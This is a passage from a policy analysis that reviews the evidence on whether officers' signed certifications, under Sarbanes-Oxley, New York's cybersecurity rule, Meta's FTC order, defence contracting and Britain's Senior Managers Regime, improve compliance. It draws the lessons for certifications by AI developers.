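She then divided the banks by certification date. The first two to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, did so on 31 July and had abnormal returns of more than 2%. On the same day, the banks that had not yet certified gained between 0.45% and 0.75% on average. Hirtle suggests that once two banks had certified, investors guessed that the others would too, so every bank's share price reflected most of the good news at once. Adding each bank's abnormal return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day gives a total gain of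 0.85% to 1%.

The 25 next largest bank holding companies, whose officers did not yet have to give sworn statements, had no significant abnormal returns on those days. They averaged about $10 billion of assets, against $85 billion for the banks covered by the order, but the smaller covered banks did gain. This makes it less likely that general banking news explains the result.

Among the covered banks, the gains were larger at those with more business loans and more bad loans, which outsiders find hard to value. They were also larger at banks whose debt the two main credit-rating agencies rated differently. As with Andersen's clients, the oath seems to have mattered most where investors had the least information.

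This is good evidence that some investors valued the signature, but Hirtle arrived at her main estimate after the simpler test found nothing significant, and the estimate depends heavily on prices from a single day, the day after President Bush signed the Act. She also found that analysts' forecasts of the covered banks' earnings came closer together over the following year, compared with forecasts for the uncovered banks, which she reads as a possible lasting gain in the quality of the covered banks' accounts. But by then the uncovered banks' officers were also certifying their reports, so the requirement to sign can't easily explain a lasting difference.

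| Study | Companies | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 688 due to certify by 14 August | Returns, trading volume and volatility | No significant reaction |
| Chang and colleagues | Companies that certified by 14 August | Returns and dealers' price gaps | Positive returns and narrower gaps |
| Griffin and Lont | 645 due to certify by 14 August | Size of price moves in either direction | Larger moves around the order, the Act and the deadline |
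| Hirtle | 40 bank holding companies | Returns on 31 July and on certification day | Total gain of 0.85% to 1% |

Investors may also have cared who was signing. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) argue in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification* that a chief executive's background affects how credible his certification is. If so, some of the signature's value comes from the signer's reputation.

All of these studies measure what investors believed. A price rise would show that investors trusted the accounts more, whether or not an officer had done anything to make them more reliable.

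### More cautious accounts

Other researchers have looked for changes in the accounts themselves, focusing on accruals, the entries that make a year's profit differ from the cash the company received. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the company counts the sale in December. It must also estimate how many customers will never pay, and a manager who wants a higher profit can set that estimate low.

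Outsiders can't see these guesses, so they estimate them. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, use a standard model, which they fit to each industry in each year:

accruals / assets = a × (1 / assets) + b × (change in revenue / assets) + c × (property and equipment / assets) + residual

Assets here are those at the end of the previous year. The model predicts a normal level of accruals from a company's size, growth and stock of equipment. When calculating this level, Cohen and colleagues leave out revenue growth that customers have not yet paid for, since the company might have exaggerated those sales. Researchers treat the difference between actual and normal accruals, called "discretionary" accruals, as a sign that managers adjusted the profit.

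Discretionary accruals are a rough measure of manipulation. In the sample used by Cohen and colleagues, they averaged 11% of assets in one direction or the other, which is implausibly large for routine manipulation. When the researchers examined the financial statements of 12 companies with very high values, more than half had written off failed investments or gone through large restructurings, which an honest company would also have to record.

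Financial reporting became more cautious after 2002. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that discretionary accruals were lower after the Act and the certification rule than before, and that companies recorded losses more quickly than gains. Officers might be expected to act this way if they feared having certified profits that turned out to be false, since they were unlikely to be prosecuted for reporting too little profit.

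However, a company that exaggerates its likely losses this year can reverse them next year and report a profit it didn't earn in that period. Zhou (2008) points out in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that more conservative reporting could therefore be consistent with more manipulation, and describes the early findings on the Act as inconclusive.

### A shift from the books to the business

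A manager can also raise this year's profit without misstating anything. He can cut research or advertising, offer discounts in December so that customers buy before January, or make goods he doesn't expect to sell soon. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year and sells 100,000 units. If it makes only those units, each carries $100 of the fixed costs, and the whole $10 million counts against the year's profit. If it makes 200,000, each carries $50, so only $5 million counts against this year's profit. The other $5 million is recorded as part of the value of the unsold stock.

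Managers can also raise reported earnings by changing what the company does, such as cutting research or producing more goods than it can sell. Researchers call this real earnings management. It can harm a company more than optimistic bookkeeping, because the research doesn't happen and the unsold goods may spoil. It is also harder for an auditor to object to, since the accounts correctly describe what the company did. In a 2005 survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of managers said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

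Cohen and colleagues studied 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. Discretionary accruals grew over the period, were unusually high in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the Act. Real earnings management, by contrast, declined before 2002 and rose significantly afterwards. The same shift appeared among the companies most likely to have managed their earnings to reach a target, which were those that had only just beaten the previous year's profit, met analysts' forecasts or avoided a loss.

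If this is right, certification and the other reforms led firms to manipulate their accounts less and their business operations more, which an officer could do and still sign truthfully. Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the Act caused the fall in accruals or whether bad publicity and highly visible prosecutions did. More simply, accruals might have returned towards normal without any new law, because 2000 and 2001 were exceptionally bad years.

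Later work has weakened the finding about real earnings management. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined it with other samples and definitions and with data from after 2005. They had mixed success replicating the original results. Their work supports many of the original conclusions, but the decline in accrual earnings management and the rise in real earnings management depend partly on research design choices, and firms' tendency to substitute one for the other was weaker after the Act.

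*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disagrees more sharply, finding that accrual manipulation and real earnings management both fell soon after the reforms. In the long run, accrual manipulation returned to its old level, while real earnings management stayed lower. Firms probably reported accruals more cautiously for a few years after 2002, but researchers still dispute whether the improvement lasted and whether managers found other ways to reach their targets.

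### Weaknesses that came out too late

Restatements offer a more direct test of what officers were signing. When a company restates its accounts because its controls failed, anyone can check whether it had reported the weakness at the time. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, did this for companies whose errors could be traced to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness during the misstated period, and the share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to report one, which suggests that some companies stayed silent out of self-interest.

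A later study counted 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004, when section 404 took effect, and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association. Only 134, about one in five, had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the other 525 companies, 314 acknowledged when they restated that their controls had been weak.

These reports came under section 404, but the same companies' officers were also signing section 302 certifications every quarter. At several hundred companies, then, officers signed while the company had unreported weaknesses that it later admitted. The sample excludes companies that found a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate anything, so the figures don't measure how often the system succeeded in this way. Even so, the signature did not guarantee that officers would find serious problems or report them.

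Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that companies that had reported their control weaknesses before a restatement fared worse afterwards than companies that had not disclosed theirs. They were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to lose managers and auditors. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to face SEC sanctions.

Rice and colleagues suggest that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that he didn't know about it. Disclosure also seems to give him no protection. The lawsuits and departures that followed disclosure might have happened anyway, since the openly reported weaknesses may simply have been more serious. But nothing in the results suggests that companies or managers were penalized for staying silent, and Rice and colleagues conclude that enforcement was unlikely to give companies a strong incentive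 to comply.

### What the controls cost, and what the signature cost

Most complaints about the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley concern section 404. In 2003 the SEC estimated that management's yearly assessment would cost about $91,000 per company, not counting the auditor. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies after the first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey included auditors' fees and covered large companies with average revenue of about $5 billion, but companies had clearly expected to pay much less.

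Costs fell later. Yeager reported that in 2007 the SEC issued guidance that let companies fit the assessment to their size, and dropped one of the two opinions auditors had been giving on controls. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that the average cost at companies subject to the auditor's attestation had fallen from $2.87 million before these reforms to $2.33 million after them. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of 13%, or about $219,000, in the year a company lost its exemption from the attestation.

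Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) gives the clearest evidence of what this spending achieved. It compares companies just above and just below a public float of $75 million. Those above had to comply with section 404 from late 2004, while those below were exempt from the whole section for several more years. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a difference between them is probably due to section 404. Iliev found that audit fees roughly doubled for the companies that had to comply, and that their reported earnings became more conservative. He concluded that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

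In his comparison, executives on both sides of the line were signing section 302 certifications, so the more cautious accounting above the line must have come from something else, most likely the testing and the audit. At least at small companies, the signature alone had left room for accounting to improve.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that the Act's direct costs were substantial, fell hardest on smaller companies and declined over time. Claims that the Act discouraged risk-taking or drove companies away from American stock markets remained unproven. The quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but they found only weak evidence that the Act had caused this.

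Nobody seems to have measured the cost of the section 302 signature separately. It includes the disclosure committee's time, collecting sub-certifications, lawyers' fees and perhaps higher pay or insurance for the officers. The total should be far smaller than the cost of testing several hundred controls and paying an auditor to test them again. Haslem told Yeager that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit". His study supports the claim about benefit better than the claim about cost, since share-price reactions to the 2002 oath can't show what later certifications cost.

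The SEC's pending proposal to exempt most companies from the auditor's attestation would remove the expensive safeguard and keep the cheap one, the executive's signature. Iliev's results suggest that the signature was not responsible for most of the change in firms' behavior, which weakens the case for the exemption.

### Does signing make people more honest?

Experiments can isolate the effect of the signature, which studies of whole companies can't do. Bruce Davidson and Douglas Stevens (2013) tested a certified code of ethics in a laboratory game. An investor decides how much money to entrust to a manager, the money grows, and the manager decides how much to give back. Managers did not return more when the researchers only presented them with a code of ethics. When managers could also choose to certify publicly that they would follow the code, they returned more, and investors entrusted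 more to them.

The managers in this game had a choice, but officers under section 302 must certify. A person who volunteers a promise may feel bound by it, but his willingness to make it may also be a sign that he was already honest. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting? (2014)* found that companies that included a certification voluntarily, before it became compulsory, were less likely to manipulate earnings upwards. It suggests that section 302 might make the remaining companies' accounts more credible, but that doesn't follow if the honest companies were the ones that volunteered. The others would then sign the same certification without being as honest, and investors could no longer use it to tell the two groups apart.

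#### Auditors who sign their own names

Auditors provide another test, because several countries have changed whether the partner in charge of an audit must sign the report in his own name. Britain has required this since 2009. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that after the change, abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies narrowly met earnings targets, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. The financial crisis was making auditors everywhere more careful at the time, but Carcello and Li still found an improvement when they compared British companies with companies abroad.

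The United States chose a weaker version. Since 2017, an audit firm has had to name the lead partner on a form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner does not personally sign the report. *What's in a Name?* (Lauren Cunningham and co-authors, 2019) compared audits affected by this rule with several groups of audits it should not have affected, and found no clear sign that audit quality or fees changed.

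Signing may change a person's behaviour more than being named does, which could explain the difference. But a 2014 study by Allen Blay and colleagues found no detectable improvement from a Dutch signature requirement either, so the British result may be partly due to something specific to Britain or to the timing. Audit partners also differ from chief executives in that they perform or direct the checks themselves, so a partner who is anxious about signing can do more of them the same week.

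#### The retracted study

The best-known research on signatures turned out to be unreliable. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top cheated, compared with 79% who signed at the bottom. In a field test with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Governments and companies took an interest because moving a signature line costs nothing.

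In 2020 the same five researchers, with two others, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. Five related experiments and a direct repeat of the laboratory test, with more than 1,200 participants, had all failed to find it. The following year the research blog Data Colada examined the insurance data and concluded that someone had fabricated it. Customers were about as likely to have driven 45,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000, a pattern that real drivers do not produce. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, and Data Colada later reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data too.

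The retraction does not settle whether signing at all makes people more honest, because the study mainly tested where on the form they signed. It does mean legislators should ignore the advice, still found in some guides to form design, that signing at the top improves honesty.

A much larger experiment from 2025 offers better evidence. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues asked 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play a tax game in which they could earn more real money by under-reporting their income. Some first made one of 21 honesty pledges and others made none. Ten of the pledges increased honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. The researchers had chosen all 21 from experts' proposals, and neither the experts nor the public predicted very well which would work.

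So a personal pledge can make some people more honest, and its wording matters a good deal. But these participants knew their own incomes and only had to decide whether to report them truthfully. A signing officer often doesn't know whether his statement is true, and a pledge of honesty does little to correct an honest mistake. Lawyers also write the certification's wording, and the officer signs it four times a year. An effect that depends on the officer stopping to think about honesty could easily fade with repetition.

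### Grading the three claimed effects

The SEC expected officers to review their reports more carefully, and the evidence that they did is weak to moderate. Firms' accounting became more cautious after 2002, possibly because officers were nervous about signing, and the British audit results suggest that signing can change a professional's work. But no study of accounts separates the effect of the signature from the effects of the audits, penalties and publicity that came with it, and the improvement may not have lasted.

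Evidence that certification moves information up to executives is weaker still. Most of the companies that later restated their accounts had reported no material weakness, and it is hard to tell whether their officers didn't know about the problems or knew and kept quiet. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) studied audits from the early years of section 404, when the companies' officers were already certifying every quarter. They found that auditors, rather than the companies, had detected about three-quarters of the control flaws still unrepaired at the end of the year, and that companies often rated a flaw as less serious than the auditor did.

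The evidence on blame is mostly unfavourable to certification. Prosecutors and the SEC have rarely brought cases based on a false certification alone. Rice and colleagues' results are worse for supporters than a lack of enforcement would be, because companies that admitted their weaknesses seem to have had more trouble afterwards than those that didn't.

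## Evidence from certifications of cybersecurity, privacy and conduct

In cybersecurity and privacy, officers certify that protective measures are in place. An AI developer's officer would sign something closer to this than to a certification of accounts. There is less evidence than in accounting, because researchers have rarely compared companies that had to certify with similar companies that didn't. Most of the evidence comes from enforcement cases, which can show that a regulator caught a false certificate but not that signing made other companies safer.

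### New York's yearly cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will also oversee AI developers under the RAISE Act, has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to certify their cybersecurity every year since 2018. Its rule, 23 NYCRR 500, requires each firm to assess its risks, build a security programme on that assessment, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

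According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company that found any gap could not at first certify compliance for that year, even if the gap was minor and staff had fixed it quickly. Neither the chief executive nor the head of security had to sign the certificate (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) now requires a company to file one of two documents by 15 April each year. It can certify that it "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year. Otherwise it must acknowledge that it didn't, list every section it materially breached, describe the extent of each breach, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are finished. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign either document.

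An officer who knows about a serious gap can therefore sign a truthful statement, an option SB 1047 did not clearly provide. DFS also gets a list of companies with known problems before it inspects anyone. It doesn't seem to have published how many companies file acknowledgments. If hardly any do, signers are probably reading "materially" very generously or not looking very hard for gaps.

The certificate has no qualifier such as "to my knowledge". The company must base it on data and documents good enough to establish compliance, and must keep them for five years in case DFS asks for them. This is close to a duty of inquiry backed by spot checks. Larger companies must also have independent audits, which their internal auditors may do. DFS doesn't have to prove that anybody knew the certificate was wrong, but good faith, recklessness and intent affect the size of the penalty.

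#### Four settlements over improper certificates

| Company | Penalty | How the problem came to light | What undermined the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, March 2021 | $1.5 million | A routine DFS examination | The company never properly investigated a break-in and had no full risk assessment |
| National Securities, April 2021 | $3 million | A DFS investigation of four break-ins, only two of which the company had reported to DFS | Email lacked multi-factor authentication, and two break-ins went unreported |
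| First Unum and Paul Revere, May 2021 | $1.8 million | The companies reported two break-ins | Multi-factor authentication covered only part of the email system |
| Healthplex, August 2025 | $2 million | A phishing attack, which the company reported more than four months late | Email lacked multi-factor authentication, and staff had no policy for deleting old messages |

Intruders had got into all four businesses before DFS questioned a certificate. The breach at Residential Mortgage Services might have escaped notice without an examination. An employee there approved several login requests that she had not made, and an intruder entered her email account four times over two days. Staff blocked the intruder but did not investigate further. Regulation Tomorrow recounts that the company filed its certificate for 2019 while the examiners were still at work. The examiners found that the company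 had never established whose data was in the mailbox. Vullo (2018), in *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*, had told the heads of regulated companies that cybersecurity was now part of every regular examination. An examination also led to the $30 million settlement with Robinhood Crypto in 2022, which covered improper certificates and much larger failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

The First Unum case shows that an honest mistake does little to protect a company that certifies compliance. By the time of the second break-in, the company had installed multi-factor authentication, but a configuration error let more computers bypass it than staff had intended. The company certified compliance again. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* suggests that DFS might have forgiven the slow installation or the error, but would not tolerate what it saw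 as a false certification. On this view, the company should have declined to certify and documented its plans to fix the problem.

DFS found that Healthplex's four yearly certificates from 2018 to 2021 were all improper. According to Pillsbury, the company had protected its email with multi-factor authentication but did not carry the protection over when it moved to a new system. None of the four certificates revealed the gap, and the compromised mailbox held more than 100,000 emails. An officer who had asked for a current list of systems without multi-factor authentication would probably have found the gap in an afternoon.

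#### What the penalties were for

Each sum covers every violation in its settlement, so nobody can tell how much the false certificate added. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* explains that National Securities' 2018 certificate was false because of the missing authentication and the unreported break-ins, which were already violations. Clifford Chance (2021) also lists those two violations and the false certificate as the grounds for the $3 million.

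DFS could fine a company for the certificate alone. State banking law allows a penalty for any required report that contains false or misleading information, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021). Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* says that the person who signed could also be personally liable. But companies have paid the penalties so far, and DFS doesn't appear to have penalised a signer in any published cybersecurity settlement.

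NYDFS doesn't always cite a false certification when it penalizes a company. In April 2026 two Delta Dental companies agreed to pay $2.25 million over a theft of about 60,000 files, and Pillsbury lists four kinds of violation without mentioning a false certification. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) doesn't mention one either in describing the $250,000 settlement that August with Order Express, a small money transmitter. Order Express had a written risk assessment, so a signer who checked only that the document existed would have missed that it did not consider threats specific to the company or whether existing controls were adequate.

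Delta Dental also had to promise not to recover the penalty from an insurer or anyone else, much as officers normally must when they settle with the SEC.

DFS enforces the underlying rule. Eight car insurers paid a total of more than $19 million in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Fines Auto Insurance Companies $19 Million Over Data Breaches* (2025). This enforcement makes the effect of the signature harder to isolate, because a company might improve its security for fear of being fined over a breach, regardless of who signs the yearly form.

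*What Work?*, a study held by Georgia Tech, tests the New York rule and three other interventions by checking whether the trend in reported breaches changed after each one began. It allows for changes in reporting requirements, which is essential because a rule that makes companies report breaches can raise the count even as security improves. But the method tests the New York rule as a whole, so it cannot show whether a fall in breaches came from encryption, authentication, examinations or the certificate. The 2023 change would be a better test of the signature if the same amendment had not also tightened many of the technical requirements.

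### Mark Zuckerberg's certifications to the FTC

In July 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over broken privacy promises. The settlement order requires Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's designated compliance officers to certify separately every quarter that the company is complying with the mandated privacy programme. They must also certify once a year that it is complying with the order as a whole. The FTC says a false certification would expose each of them to civil and criminal penalties. A statement by the FTC's majority (2019) described this as accountability at the individual level.

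Having two sets of signers reduces the risk that a chief executive will shift responsibility to a subordinate. Zuckerberg can't dismiss the compliance officers; only an independent privacy committee of the board can. The committee also meets an outside assessor every quarter without management present, according to an FTC fact sheet. A compliance officer who refused to sign could therefore explain why to the committee.

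Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because the FTC had not brought a case against Zuckerberg himself. Their objection has some force, since the certifications exposed him to liability for future statements but did not penalize him for past conduct.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order. It said the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. It also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom children could contact through its Messenger Kids app and misrepresented some app developers' access to private data. Much of that conduct predated the first certifications. Meta called the action a political stunt and challenged it in court.

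The FTC did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certification. The signers may have disclosed the gaps, or may have judged that the gaps did not amount to non-compliance. Outsiders can't tell, because the FTC doesn't routinely publish the certifications. It is fairly clear that the allegations about the programme came from the assessor's work. The FTC's proposed remedy also relied on the assessor, barring Meta from launching a new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied.

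Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. This self-reported figure is evidence of effort, but the $5 billion penalty would explain the spending at least as well as the signed certifications do. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. If so, the programme may be no weaker, but Zuckerberg would be vouching for thousands of decisions that no person had examined closely.

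### Defence contractors and paid whistleblowers

The US Defense Department has tried self-reporting, then scores, then signatures combined with outside checks. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not applying them consistently. From late 2020 contractors had to assess themselves and submit a score from minus 203 to 110, with 110 meaning full compliance.

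A newer programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Each contractor must name an "affirming official", a senior person responsible for compliance. After each assessment and once a year, that official affirms that the company has implemented the requirements for its level and will maintain them. The promise about the future is unusual, and the official can't know when signing that the company will keep it.

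Contractors with the least sensitive work assess themselves, many in the middle tier need an outside assessment every three years, and government staff assess the top tier. The department was due to begin requiring the outside assessments widely in November 2026. It estimated that a middle-tier assessment would cost a small company about $37,000 if the company does it itself and about $105,000 if an outside firm does. Between assessments, the yearly affirmation is the main assurance that a contractor still complies.

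#### The False Claims Act

Most of the pressure to be honest comes from an older law, the False Claims Act. Under it, a contractor that knowingly makes false statements to obtain government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so an officer who avoids finding out the truth gives the company little protection. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

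MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, for example, submitted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the correct score was minus 142. The company didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In a March 2025 settlement, it admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

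Each requirement has a fixed weight of one, three or five points, with partial credit allowed in a few cases. A company that scores 104 has lost 6 of the 313 points it could lose, while one that scores minus 142 has lost 252. Differences of opinion between careful assessors could not explain a gap that large.

People who knew the systems brought other cases too. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued over a score of 98 that its research arm had submitted in December 2020. The government alleged that the score described a fictitious environment and did not apply to any system on which the university handled covered defence information. Georgia Tech disputed the allegations and settled for $875,000 in September 2025. In May 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million after a former director of engineering sued over an internal system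 used for defence work.

MORSECORP might have kept an outside consultant's report to itself if nobody had been willing to go to the government, and rewards for whistleblowers help explain why somebody was. Rewards may also encourage weak claims, and a settlement doesn't prove that the whistleblower was right, but the Justice Department can decline to join a poor case or ask the court to dismiss it.

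These settlements concern scores and contract promises from before the new affirmations. Whistleblower cases start under seal and often stay there for years, so the lack of well-known cases over the affirmations means very little so far. Individuals are beginning to face some risk. In December 2025 prosecutors charged a former senior manager at a government contractor with fraud. She was a product manager rather than a chief executive, and prosecutors alleged that she had misled federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform.

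None of this measures whether contractors' networks became harder to break into. The strongest evidence that self-reporting was inadequate is the department's decision to pay for outside assessments through higher contract prices. A before-and-after comparison of assessors' scores would help, since all companies are scored on the same scale, but those that volunteered for early assessments were probably among the best prepared.

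### The software attestation form

The federal government tried requiring a signature, with much less checking, from the suppliers of the software it buys. After hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds's updates, President Biden ordered agencies in 2021 to buy software only from suppliers that developed it securely. In 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required suppliers to attest that they did, and the government released the final form in March 2024. Agencies were to collect it for critical software from that June and for other software from September.

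The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form to attest that the company consistently used certain practices. These included separating and protecting the systems on which it built software, making a good-faith effort to keep trusted sources for its code, tracking where components came from, and checking for security flaws. The company also had to tell agencies if any of this stopped being true. The form warned that a wilfully misleading answer could be a crime under section 1001, the general law on false statements to the government.

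A supplier could instead provide an assessment by an approved outside firm. If it couldn't attest to a practice, it could describe how it was managing the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem. The design therefore allowed exceptions, as New York's does.

The scheme's main weakness was that suppliers did not normally attach evidence, and nobody had a general duty to verify the claims on the forms. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger version in which suppliers would submit supporting evidence, the federal cybersecurity agency would check a sample, and officials could refer failures to the Attorney General. President Trump cancelled those provisions in June, before the checks had begun.

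In January 2026 OMB withdrew the general requirement. In its memo, OMB called the policy "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also objected that using one form for everyone had kept agencies from setting requirements for their own risks, and that the policy had not addressed insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form.

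OMB was right that the form was unproven. No public study seems to have shown that suppliers who signed it wrote safer software, and no known enforcement case tested whether the signed forms were true. But the government removed the form after less than two years of use, without ever trying the version with sample checks. The memo gave no figures for the cost of compliance or the security work it had displaced. The episode is decent evidence that a government can find an attestation without checks hard to defend, but only weak evidence about whether one with checks would work.

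### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior people in finance personally responsible without asking them to certify each year that their firm complied. It began in banks in 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. The "certification" in its name refers to the firm's yearly certification that certain employees below the top level are fit for their jobs.

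Each senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in his area, the regulators can punish him if they prove that he failed to take steps that a person in his position could reasonably have taken. The test covers what he did throughout the period, so he can't satisfy it just by signing a form at the end of the year.

The fine on Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is the closest case to AI safety. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main technology supplier. He had relied on the supplier's written assurance that it was ready, without doing enough to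 find out whether the supplier's subcontractors were ready too. A manager's sub-certification can fail in the same way.

Cases like this are rare. In the best-known earlier one, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

The PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, which ran the regime, and had little to gain by reporting no improvement. The PRA also interviewed senior people and drew on its supervisors' experience, but it had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime. The survey is better evidence that firms had clarified who was responsible for what, which they could observe directly, than that managers took fewer bad risks.

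Reform has concentrated on compliance costs. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant eventually to halve the burden. The Treasury wanted to remove the yearly fitness certificates from statute so that regulators could design something more flexible, and to reduce the number of senior appointments that need advance approval. The regulators also proposed giving firms more time to arrange approval when a manager left unexpectedly. The proposals kept the central idea of named managers with defined responsibilities and mainly reduced the paperwork around it.

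### How false certificates came to light

Regulators did best when the certificate depended on a fact that two people could check and agree on, such as whether First Unum's multi-factor authentication covered its email system, or what MORSECORP scored under published weights. Neither case required a decision about whether the company had been sensible overall. The Order Express case took more judgement, because the company had written a risk assessment and DFS had to decide whether it was good enough. DFS could still find that it wasn't, because its rule specifies what an assessment must consider.

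A precise claim is of little use, however, if nobody compares it with the facts. In New York the comparison usually began with a break-in that the company was separately required to report. An investigator looked into the break-in, found the missing safeguard and then checked the company's earlier certificates. In the defence cases a former employee often made the comparison, and at Meta an assessor with continuing access made it. The software form had fairly specific wording, but no inspector checked it regularly, and no public case over a false form followed.

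Break-ins expose false certificates slowly and leave most of them undetected. Healthplex, for example, filed its first improper certificate for 2018 and settled in 2025. Suppose 1,000 companies certify each year, 200 of them falsely, and 5% of those 200 have a break-in that leads to an investigation. DFS would learn about 10 false certificates and would be unable to tell the other 190 from true ones. A rise in settlements could mean that more companies were lying, that break-ins were more common or that investigators had improved. For safety failures that a regulator must prevent rather than discover afterwards, routine examinations such as the one at Residential Mortgage Services are a better model, even though they cost more and many of them find nothing wrong.

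Records made some of these cases much easier to prove. MORSECORP could hardly deny knowing its real score once investigators had the consultant's findings and the date it received them. New York's five-year rule makes such evidence more likely to survive.

Enforcement did lead to repairs. DFS required Healthplex to hire an independent auditor to check its authentication, and Residential Mortgage Services had to submit a new risk assessment and incident plan within 90 days. Those repairs followed investigations at companies where certification had already failed. To find out whether signing itself improves security, a regulator would need to measure security at companies that nobody had investigated. DFS could do this fairly cheaply by picking a few hundred companies at random each year, testing how much of each network multi-factor authentication covers, and comparing the results with what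 the two officers signed.
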